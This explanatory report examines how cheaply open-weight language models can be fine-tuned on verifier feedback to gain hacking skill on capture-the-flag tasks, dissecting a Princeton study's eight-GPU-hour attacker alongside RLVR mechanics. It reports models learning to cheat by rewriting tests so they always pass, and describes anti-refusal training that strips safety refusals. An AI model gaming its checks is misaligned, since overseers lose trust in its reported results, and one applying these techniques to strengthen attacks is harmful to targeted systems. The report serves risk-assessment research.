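# Adversarial fine-tuning of language models on verifier feedback, and how much small compute budgets add to dangerous capability

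## What is fine-tuning on verifier feedback, and why would an attacker want it?

Adversarial fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model to make it better at harmful tasks, or more willing to do them. One method is fine-tuning on verifier feedback. The model attempts many tasks, a program called the verifier checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training pushes the model towards the kind of attempt that passed. This kind of training can be cheap because the verifier replaces the experts who would otherwise have to write correct answers or mark the model's work. The worry is that an attacker could use it to turn a freely available model into a noticeably better hacking tool for very little money.

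The attacker first needs a model to train. A language model consists of numerical parameters, or weights, usually many billions of them. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, describes an open-weight model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that the developer cannot recall. The most advanced open-weight models lag the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and a licence that permits modification, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

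Fine-tuning continues the training of such a model on data chosen for a purpose. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory. A common shortcut is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. The weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The method assumes that the change a new behaviour requires is simple compared with everything the model has already learned.

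The assumption clearly holds for some changes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues used low-rank adapters to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. But that result concerns which requests the model would comply with, and provides little evidence about its capabilities.

### Willingness and skill

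Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguished anti-refusal training from domain-specific capability training in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, their pre-release study of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from their employer, OpenAI. Anti-refusal training makes a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Domain-specific capability training makes it better at a field such as hacking or biology, whether the trainer intends harm or only wants a good security assistant.

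Removing refusals is the easier of the two. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its scores on general benchmarks held up. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that a small training run, or even a single edit to the weights, is enough because the capabilities the developer trained into the model are still in its parameters.

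How much an attacker gains from anti-refusal training depends on the model. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests that could serve attack or defence, five of seven closed models refused every request to exploit a flaw or to demonstrate that one was exploitable, including the 157 lower-risk demonstrations. Such refusals give attackers an obvious motive to switch to open-weight models, which often refuse less or not at all. The original gpt-oss never refused on OpenAI's hacking tests. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not keep it from attempting to develop exploits when the British and American government institutes tested it for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anti-refusal training would add little to such models, so an attacker who wants more must try to make the model more skilled.

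The distinction between willingness and skill also affects how to read a test score. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. Any gain on such a test after fine-tuning combines new willingness with new skill, and the two are hard to separate. Hacking tests on which the starting model already complies measure skill more clearly, and skill is the more disputed of the two.

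### Agents, scaffolds and verifiers

Hacking takes many steps, so a model used for it normally works as an agent, which means it acts through tools, such as a command line, in repeated rounds. The program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory is called the scaffold. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, describes the process as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model issues a command, the computer returns a result, and the scaffold adds both to the memory. This continues until the verifier registers success or the agent reaches a maximum number of rounds. In the outer loop, the scaffold wipes the memory and starts a new attempt, up to a maximum number of attempts. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. The verifier returns 1 for a solved task and 0 for anything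 else, including partial solutions.

An attacker can spend money on more rounds, more attempts, a better scaffold or fine-tuning. Of these, only fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

Whether fine-tuning is practical depends heavily on the verifier. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

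- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

Hacking does well on the first four properties. A successful break-in usually leaves a plain sign, such as new access or data that should have stayed hidden. Wei and colleagues give the example of cryptography, where getting readable text from a scrambled message immediately shows that the method was right. Hacking lacks the fifth property because an attempt either works or fails. Jason Wei notes that most AI benchmarks lack it too, but that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples still yields a graded measure.

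Hacking also pays for the computing. Attackers collect over a billion dollars a year from ransomware alone, according to the estimate Wei and colleagues cite, and software companies pay legitimate researchers bounties for reporting flaws. A criminal group can therefore treat a training run as an investment.

Few other harmful tasks combine these advantages. Persuasion and fraud have measurable outcomes, but measuring them takes real people, who respond slowly and unpredictably. Biology is even harder to measure because the outcome that matters happens in a laboratory. Jason Wei gives a harmless example of slow verification: anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wallace and colleagues had to measure biological skill through written answers. For some questions, they used a language model to grade the answers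 with detailed marking guides. For another test, biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used and devised questions about what might go wrong, and the team had twelve experts take the test to set a human baseline. Wallace and colleagues also trained on several sets of multiple-choice biology questions, which do come with an answer key. But the key only checks knowledge on paper, and no program can check in seconds whether an experiment would work.

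### What a GPU-hour costs

Researchers usually state training budgets in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so eight processors running for an hour use 8 GPU-hours. The usual processor is the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. In mid-October 2026, the going rate in completed H100 rentals was $2.74 per GPU-hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows its composite price falling from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

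Wei and colleagues allowed their hypothetical attacker 8 GPU-hours, which they estimated would cost under $36. At the October prices, those hours would cost between $22 and $28. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget. At those prices, $1 million rents roughly 280,000 to 365,000 GPU-hours, more than 10,000 times what Wei and colleagues allowed.

The rental bill for a final training run leaves out much of the work. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker typically has to assemble practice tasks first, then repeat the training and testing to find a version that beats the original. Larger models also need more hardware. Wei and colleagues used a model with 32 billion parameters, whose weights take up 32 gigabytes at one byte each and fit in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte H100. Kimi K3's weights would fill 35 of these H100s before any training began,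 so a budget that is enough to train the smaller model may not be enough even to load Kimi K3.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which security students and professionals have long used for practice and competition. The organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, that a competitor can reach only by solving a security problem. The flag might be inside an encrypted file or on a server with a known type of flaw. Competitors receive a description of the challenge and usually some files, and they submit the flag to prove they solved it.

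Checking therefore takes almost no effort. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembles 658 training challenges and describes two ways of handling flags. In some challenges, the organisers choose the flag beforehand and store a scrambled fingerprint of it, and a small program compares each submission with that fingerprint. Other challenges generate a new flag every time they start, so memorising an old one doesn't help.

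Wei and colleagues call verifiers for hacking tasks perfect, which is slightly too strong. Zhuo and colleagues found four bugs in the challenge collection they used, where people had recorded the flags by hand. A correct flag also proves only that the agent obtained the string, not how. Solutions to many competition challenges are published online, so Wallace and colleagues blocked the sites that carried them when they gave gpt-oss a web browser. With such precautions, checking flags is still far more reliable than any check available in biology.

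Three CTF benchmarks recur in the research. InterCode-CTF takes its challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. NYU CTF draws on New York University's annual student security competition. Cybench collects challenges from four professional-level competitions. The figures below come from Zhuo and colleagues, who left out some tasks from the first two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Level | Challenges in the original set | Challenges counted by Zhuo and colleagues | Of these, web or program exploitation |
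|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 100 | 91 | 4 |
| NYU CTF | University | 200 | 192 | 52 |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The last column covers attacks on websites and on flaws in running programs, the categories that most resemble breaking into someone else's machine. Most of the other tasks involve breaking codes, analyzing compiled programs, or recovering hidden data from files. InterCode-CTF has hardly any exploitation tasks, so a higher score there mostly reflects improvement on beginners' puzzles. Cybench is harder, but it has only 40 challenges, so solving one more raises the score by 2.5 percentage points. Different teams also discard different broken tasks (Wei and colleagues kept 90 from InterCode-CTF), so small differences between papers mean little.

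### Counting attempts

A language model's output has some randomness in it, so the same agent may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next. The standard measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, researchers run an agent n times on a challenge, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n recorded ones are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over all challenges.

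Suppose an agent makes 12 attempts at a challenge and succeeds in 3. Its pass@1 is 3/12, or 25%. There are 495 ways to pick four of the 12 attempts, and 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. Allowing four attempts instead of one roughly triples the score without any training. On a second challenge, the agent fails all 12 attempts, so the pass@k estimate is zero for every k. Averaged over the two challenges, the agent's pass@1 is 12.5% and its pass@4 is about 37%.

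A high pass@4 is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked and can tolerate the failed ones. The verifier identifies the successful attempt, but whether failures are tolerable depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that the attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that change with each attempt, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. For a target that allows only one try, pass@1 is the relevant number.

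### The question in measurable form

How much fine-tuning raises the success rate depends on the compute budget, starting model, test and number of attempts, and on the baseline used for comparison. Papers report the rise in either percentage points or relative terms, so readers need to check which is meant. A move from 20% to 30% is a gain of 10 percentage points and a relative gain of 50%.

The choice of comparison matters more. The simplest comparison is with the starting model under identical conditions, which isolates the effect of the training. An attacker would also want to know how much the same money would help if spent on extra attempts or a better scaffold. For everyone else, the relevant comparison is with what attackers can already obtain. The harm a model adds beyond existing models and tools is called its marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues emphasized marginal risk for gpt-oss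 because a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after releasing the weights. They compared their fine-tuned versions with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

How much fine-tuning helps an attacker can depend heavily on what it is compared with. For example, $30 of fine-tuning might raise a model's pass@1 from 25% to 40%, a large improvement over the starting model. But if the starting model reaches 45% when the attacker spends the $30 on repeated attempts instead, the training helps only against targets that allow a single try. And if another open-weight model scores 50% on its first attempt without further training, at a similar running cost, the attacker has no reason to train anything.

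## How does a pass-or-fail check make a model better?

Countdown is a number puzzle in which the player combines a few whole numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. With 2, 3 and 6 and a target of 12, one solution is 2 × 3 + 6. A verifier for Countdown is a few lines of code that check whether a proposed expression equals the target and uses the right numbers. The program needs no stored solution and returns 1 or 0 almost instantly.

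To attempt the puzzle, a language model writes some working and then an expression, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes the weights so that some attempts become more probable and others less. In both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier's results determine which attempts those are.

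### Imitating the successes

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model attempts every puzzle in a training set, often several times. The verifier checks the attempts, and the trainer discards the failures. The trainer fine-tunes the model to imitate the successful attempts, which means raising the probability of each token in them, given the tokens before it. The improved model can then attempt the puzzles again, and the cycle repeats until it stops improving.

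Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model produces attempt y at puzzle x, and let r(x, y) be the verifier's score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The fine-tuning step maximises the sum of r(x, y) · log π(y | x) over all recorded attempts. Failed attempts have r = 0, so they add nothing to the sum.

The method goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J was given ten worked examples of commonsense multiple-choice questions and reasoned through thousands more. With the worked examples alone, it answered 36.6% of the test questions correctly. After repeated rounds of training on its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, it answered 68.8% correctly. Training GPT-J on the correct answers without reasoning gave 60.0%.

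A puzzle that the model never solves contributes nothing to this training loop. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. This raised the commonsense score to 72.5%. On two-digit addition, one round raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. The method works when knowing the answer makes the reasoning easier to reconstruct. It would probably do less for a CTF challenge, since the flag is usually an arbitrary string that is little help in working out how to find it.

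Checking only the final answer also lets bad reasoning through. A random guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, and the filter keeps those lucky attempts along with the well-reasoned ones. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's output more random to collect more successes, more correct answers came with faulty reasoning, and the trained model got worse. Lucky guesses are much rarer in Countdown, and rarer still when the answer is a long hidden string.

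### Learning from the failures too

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning throws away every failed attempt, which on hard puzzles means most of the computing. RLVR uses the failures as well. Its objective, in the simplest form, is

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over puzzles x from the training set and attempts y that the current model makes at them. As Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, this average is simply the model's pass@1 on the training puzzles.

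The usual way to raise it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle, the verifier scores them, and each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts a puzzle eight times and succeeds twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73. Each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The training step raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six failures, with a weight of 0.58. The updated model then makes a new group of attempts at the next puzzle.

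The table shows how the size of the update for one puzzle depends on the number of successes. The last column comes from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which proves that this size scales with the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G for k successes in G attempts.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Scale of the update |
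|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A single success among seven failures is strongly reinforced, but a group split evenly between successes and failures changes the model's weights most. A group in which every attempt failed, or every attempt succeeded, has no effect because all the results are the same.

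GRPO also needs less hardware than proximal policy optimization, the older method it adapts. That method trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. *DeepSeekMath* scored attempts with a learned reward model, which RLVR replaces with the verifier. Many implementations also limit how far one update can move the model and penalise it for drifting from a reference copy.

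Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so if the model plans a solution well and then makes a mistake on the last line, training discourages the good plan along with the mistake. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write fast programs for graphics processors. Rewarding the plan and the code separately worked better than giving the whole attempt a single reward. The problem is likely to be worse for a hacking agent, which may issue dozens of commands before the verifier returns its one result.

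### The cold start

RLVR needs at least one success in a group before it can learn anything from a hard puzzle. If the model solves a puzzle with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is

1 − (1 − p)^8

About 34% of groups are useful when p = 0.05, compared with 0.8% when p = 0.001.

The starting model's success rate matters most on a small budget. Suppose one attempt takes a minute on one GPU. Eight GPU-hours then allow 480 attempts, or 60 groups of eight. At a 5% success rate, about 20 of those groups contain a success. At 0.1%, the whole budget would more likely than not produce no successes, leaving the model unchanged. Small budgets therefore help most with tasks that the starting model already solves occasionally.

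In practice, training sets contain many problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems on which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, had made 64 attempts each. On average, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight attempts, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. Larger groups help with hard problems but require more attempts. Getting 95% of the ideal signal takes 11 attempts per group when the success rate is 50% and 69 when it is 5%.

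Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the extreme case with a puzzle about finding a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one branch. When the network had ten branches of ten points each, their 1.5-billion-parameter model never found the path. They tried four reinforcement learning methods, including three with additions that might help when rewards are rare, but none raised the success rate above zero. All four methods worked on a network with three branches of three points, where the model started at about 20%.

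Mixing in easier puzzles with five branches of five points did help. The model learned those first and then solved the ten-branch version, with no change to the training algorithm. But the easier puzzles had to exercise the right skill. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in puzzles with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop, and it never solved the ten-branch version.

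Partial credit can also help when a model never passes the check. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes problems on which a 4-billion-parameter model never passed all the tests, so plain GRPO stagnated. Rewarding the share of tests passed got training started, though the full-pass rate stayed below 1%. When training went back to rewarding only full passes, the success rate rose suddenly after a period of exploration, eventually to nearly 100%. A CTF flag has no such intermediate score, so a trainer would have to devise one or find easier challenges.

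Researchers also still use the answer-revealing trick from 2022. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained models for defensive security analysis, such as matching the description of a software flaw to the right entry in a standard catalogue of 944 weaknesses. When all eight attempts at a question fell short, they showed the model the answer, collected reasoning that led to it, filtered out poor examples and trained on the rest. Across four models and 12 tests, the average score was 15.8 percentage points higher than that of the starting models. GRPO alone accounted for 11.5 of those points.

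### Borrowing a stronger model's solutions

A more direct fix for the cold start is to have a stronger model attempt the tasks first. The trainer collects its attempts, keeps those that pass the verifier and fine-tunes the weaker model to imitate them. The weaker model then starts RLVR with a success rate high enough to produce mixed groups.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of warm-up very common. They collected about 16,000 Countdown attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. Woo and colleagues were training a model to write programs in Triton, and they needed a warm-up because models of around 8 billion parameters often struggle with the language's basic syntax. They had much larger models produce about 60,000 example programs with reasoning, trained their model to imitate these, and then began reinforcement learning. The finished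 model matched or beat models with more than 100 billion parameters on a test of Triton programs.

That result also shows why warm-ups complicate claims that training took little compute. Some of the skill came from the larger models, and the final run's GPU-hours don't include the compute used to train them.

### Loss of variety and overfitting

The Countdown puzzle with 2, 3 and 6 has a second solution, 3 × (6 − 2). Suppose a model finds 2 × 3 + 6 on 20% of attempts and 3 × (6 − 2) on 2%. Both pass, but the model produces the first ten times as often, so training reinforces it ten times as often. Over many rounds, the first solution can crowd out the second. The objective doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a general property of RLVR objectives. Losing the second solution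 is harmless on this puzzle, but the model may need the same approach for other puzzles.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), Huang, Xu and colleagues traced part of the loss of variety to individual words. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" often mark the point where a model changes course, and standard GRPO made them less likely to appear as low-probability choices. Imitation training also reduces variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the loss at each training stage. In one family of models, the RLVR stage removed 37% of the original variety on school mathematics problems, and only imitation stages removed more.

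Long training can make a model worse when it gets many tries. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. An attacker who can retry freely could therefore end up worse off after long training, even though pass@1 improves. Researchers dispute whether RLVR can also create new ability, and this result doesn't settle the question.

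In the same run, the model overfit its training problems. After epoch 5, its success rate on them rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its score on separate test problems stayed at about 72%. By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the weight went to problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts.

Both problems grow with the length of training, and most of the benefit comes early. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), the first epoch produced around 80% of the final gain in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A trainer with little money and an untouched model can therefore get much of the available improvement and stop before the problems set in. But with only a few practice tasks, the first epoch ends quickly, and repeating the same tasks brings overfitting sooner.

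### Passing the check without doing the task

Training rewards whatever passes the verifier, including cheating. Khalifa and colleagues built a version of Countdown to measure this. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or making the test always report success. A separate check, which is never used in training, records whether the model solved the original puzzle.

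When eight models went straight into RLVR, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. Most of those six learned to cheat too when they were first given a warm-up on o4-mini's attempts. About 1.2% of those attempts were cheats, which had survived the filter because they passed the test. Reinforcement learning then made cheating more common, and one 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. In some models, cheating replaced honest solutions they had previously produced. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all after the same warm-up.

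The same thing happens in less artificial settings. Models asked to write new, faster programs for graphics processors have learned to pass the tests by calling an existing library to do the calculation. Woo and colleagues found that two earlier fine-tuned models did this more often than the models they were fine-tuned from. To prevent it, the researchers used a stricter verifier that combined fixed rules with a language model that judged whether the program did the calculation itself. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports another remedy, tested on the same rewritable version of Countdown. Training rewarded attempts for resembling demonstrations of the task as well as for passing the verifier. The resulting model almost never cheated and solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true check.

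CTF flags are harder to cheat than tests the agent can edit, as long as the agent cannot access the program that checks them. An agent can still reach a flag by a route the organisers never intended. If that route is a real flaw in the target, learning to exploit it is still useful to an attacker. But if the route exists only because of how someone set up the exercise, training raises the score on similar exercises and teaches little that would work elsewhere.

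### Slow tasks and tasks without a second try

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, so the task must be repeatable. If a target allows only one try, the group has one member, its reward equals the group mean, and the advantage is zero. For such targets, a trainer has to train the model on copies and hope the skill carries over to the originals.

Speed matters as much. A run with 100 groups of eight needs 800 checked attempts. A computer can check that many Countdown answers quickly, but in biology they would mean 800 laboratory experiments, and each update would have to wait for results. Even software tasks can be slow. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that an agent's attempts take extra time because the model has to wait for its tools and reprocess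 a growing record of what has happened. In the simplest training systems, the update also waits for the slowest attempt in the batch, leaving other processors idle.

### Where the computing goes

Most of the computing usually goes into generating attempts. Gholipour and colleagues collected measurements, including their own, in which generation took between 49% and over 90% of the time in each training step. Longer answers increase this share. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when that limit was doubled.

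Rejection-sampling fine-tuning often takes less compute than RLVR because the trainer can generate a batch of attempts once and train on it repeatedly. In RLVR, the model changes with every update, so the trainer has to keep generating new attempts. The compute needed for generation scales with the number of puzzles, the number of attempts per puzzle and the length of each attempt. One pass through 500 puzzles, with eight attempts per puzzle and 3,700 tokens per attempt, generates about 15 million tokens.

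Running the verifier can take very little compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models in Cantonese, reports 0.003 hours of reward computation over the 150 training steps of its first RLVR stage. That stage took 11 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 33 for one with 30 billion. At October's rate of $2.74 per H100 hour, such runs would cost about $30 and $90.

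Compute use rises quickly as runs and answers get longer. In the second stage of the same project, the larger model alone took 1,223 GPU-hours. Some of its attempts ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens, and these took up most of the time. Huang and colleagues used far more, 81,204 GPU-hours, on a single run with a 32-billion-parameter model to test whether their method kept training stable over 3,000 steps.

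Across both stages and both models, the Cantonese project's successful RLVR runs used 1,697 GPU-hours, and failed runs used another 775.

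## What did eight GPU-hours buy in the Princeton study?

Wei and colleagues used 8 H100 GPU-hours, costing under $36, to raise an agent's success rate on a set of high-school hacking puzzles by more than 40% in relative terms. That figure compares the agent's success over many attempts with its success on one. The gain came from rewriting the agent's prompts between attempts. The study also tried training the model's weights, which produced a much smaller gain.

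Wei and colleagues published the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They aimed to show that testing a model once, in one fixed form, underestimates what an attacker could do with it.

### The attacker and the tasks

The attacker in the study has an open-weight model and a small budget. The model is Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which runs in a scaffold that researchers at New York University built for CTF challenges. Wei and colleagues ruled out outside help from stronger models, hints and worked solutions, so the agent could learn only from its own attempts and the verifier's response. They did this because outside knowledge would make it harder to establish, for legal purposes, how much the model contributed to the harm.

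Wei and colleagues took their tasks from InterCode-CTF. They dropped ten, seven because they needed servers that no longer worked, two because they required looking at images and one because it lacked files. They ran the agent ten times on each of the remaining 90 to see how hard it was, sorted the tasks into five difficulty bands, and drew from every band to make a development set of 54 tasks and a test set of 36. The attacker practises on the development set, and the test set stands in for the real targets.

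The unmodified agent, limited to 20 rounds per attempt, had an average pass@1 of 0.58 on the test set, which means it solved about 21 of the 36 tasks with one try at each. This is the baseline for the 40% figure.

### Targets that remember earlier attempts

Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if each attempt changes it, as when a login page locks after several wrong passwords. A target is non-stateful if the attacker can reset or copy it. The agent can retry only on non-stateful targets. On a stateful target, it gets one attempt and cannot undo a bad step within it.

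Wei and colleagues used the same resettable puzzles to represent both kinds of target. For stateful targets, they counted only one attempt per task. This probably overstates how well the agent would do against a defended system, because a puzzle doesn't raise an alarm or lock the agent out halfway through.

The attacker can still prepare for a stateful target by practising on a copy. Wei and colleagues call the compute used for this preparation adaptation-time compute, and the compute used during the attack deployment-time compute. Preparation can improve the agent in general, so the attacker can do it once and use the result against many targets. Extra compute during an attack helps with the current target, and the attacker has to use more for the next one.

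### Five ways to spend the budget

During an attack, the attacker can allow more attempts or more rounds within each attempt. The attacker can also have the model revise its prompt. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record and writes advice on what to avoid and what to try, which the scaffold adds to the instructions for the next attempt.

Before an attack, the attacker can retrain the model on its own successes, which Wei and colleagues call self-training. Or the attacker can leave the weights unchanged and improve the agent's workflow, the sequence of planning, reasoning and tool use that the scaffold imposes. The model generates each new workflow using the scores of all earlier versions, and the attacker then scores it on the development set.

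The table shows how much compute each option used and how many of the 36 test tasks remained unsolved. The starting points in the last column differ because Wei and colleagues give two slightly different averages for the unmodified agent's single attempts, 15.1 and 16.2 unsolved tasks. The baseline success rate of 0.58 corresponds to 15.1 unsolved tasks.

| Option | When the attacker pays | Usable with only one try? | Cost on the 36 test tasks | Unsolved tasks, before and after |
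|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During the attack | No | Up to 33 attempts per task for 8 GPU-hours | 15.1 → 7.0 (ten attempts) |
| More rounds per attempt | During the attack | Yes | 2.53 GPU-hours at 40 rounds | 16.2 → 15.1 (30 rounds instead of 20) |
| Rewritten prompts | During the attack | No | Up to 15 attempts per task for 8 GPU-hours | 16.2 → 6.7 (ten attempts) |
| Self-training | Before the attack | Yes | 7.1 GPU-hours | 16.2 → 16.8 (five epochs) |
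| Revised workflow | Before the attack | Yes | About 2.1 GPU-hours per revision, plus 1.3 for the final test | 16.2 → 13.2 (two revisions) |

Wei and colleagues tried limits of up to 80 rounds per attempt and found no improvement beyond 40. The agent often got stuck. In one attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, it began repeating the same answer in round 5 and continued until the rounds ran out. Longer attempts also produced more output that the scaffold couldn't read, perhaps because the record grew too long for the model to handle.

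Revising the workflow raised the share of tasks solved in a single attempt from 55% to 63%, the largest such improvement in these counts. Two revisions fit within the eight GPU-hours. Much of the benefit came from eliminating output-format errors, which had caused the unmodified agent to fail about three tasks per run. Results varied a lot between revisions because the model had little to guide it except each version's overall score, and the ninth revision was no better than the second.

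### What the training achieved

For self-training, Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on the 54 development tasks and collected 33 successful trajectories. They then did one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on these trajectories, skipping the step that shows the model the answers to tasks it missed.

Collecting the trajectories took 1.68 GPU-hours, training for five epochs took 4.30, and evaluation on the test set took 1.12. Training ran on 16 H100s, so it would have lasted about 16 minutes. At the study's prices, the total of 7.1 GPU-hours cost roughly $32, not counting any earlier runs.

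After five epochs, the trained model scored better than the original on the test set, however many attempts it was allowed, which surprised Wei and colleagues given how few examples they had used. After ten epochs, the model did better on its first attempt at the development tasks, which it had trained on, but worse on both the development and test sets when it had many attempts. This is probably because longer training makes its attempts less varied.

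The paper's failure counts make the benefit less certain. In single attempts on the test set, the original model left an average of 16.2 tasks unsolved, compared with 16.8 after five epochs of training and 16.6 after ten. This lack of improvement is hard to reconcile with the better test scores. The differences are small enough to be chance, so training on the 33 trajectories probably changed the single-attempt success rate very little. The counts do support the finding about variety, since the agent got stuck repeating itself twice as often after ten epochs (1.8 cases per run, up from 0.9).

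*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that the CTF-Dojo team accepted trajectories for training because they produced a correct flag, without examining how the agent had obtained it. Wei and colleagues selected their trajectories by the same rule. Their training set had only 33 examples, so a few lucky guesses or remembered flags would make up a noticeable share of it.

Even if the training helped somewhat, it was a poor use of this budget. It leaves enough compute for at most three attempts at each test task. The untrained model could make three attempts at each in about 0.7 GPU-hours, for roughly $3, and solve about 72% of the tasks. Training looks better for an attacker with many targets, because it only has to be done once, or for one whose targets allow a single try. But revising the workflow has the same two advantages, and it solved three more tasks per run.

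### Where the 40% comes from

A 40% relative gain on a baseline of 0.58 gives about 0.81 (0.58 × 1.4), an absolute gain of 23 percentage points. The agent went from solving about 21 of the 36 tasks to solving about 29.

Rewriting prompts produced the largest gain within eight GPU-hours. In a plain-language account, *The “Bubble” of Risk*, the study's first author, Boyi Wei, also calls it the strategy with the highest risk potential. But the agent was also getting more attempts, which would have produced most of the improvement without any rewriting.

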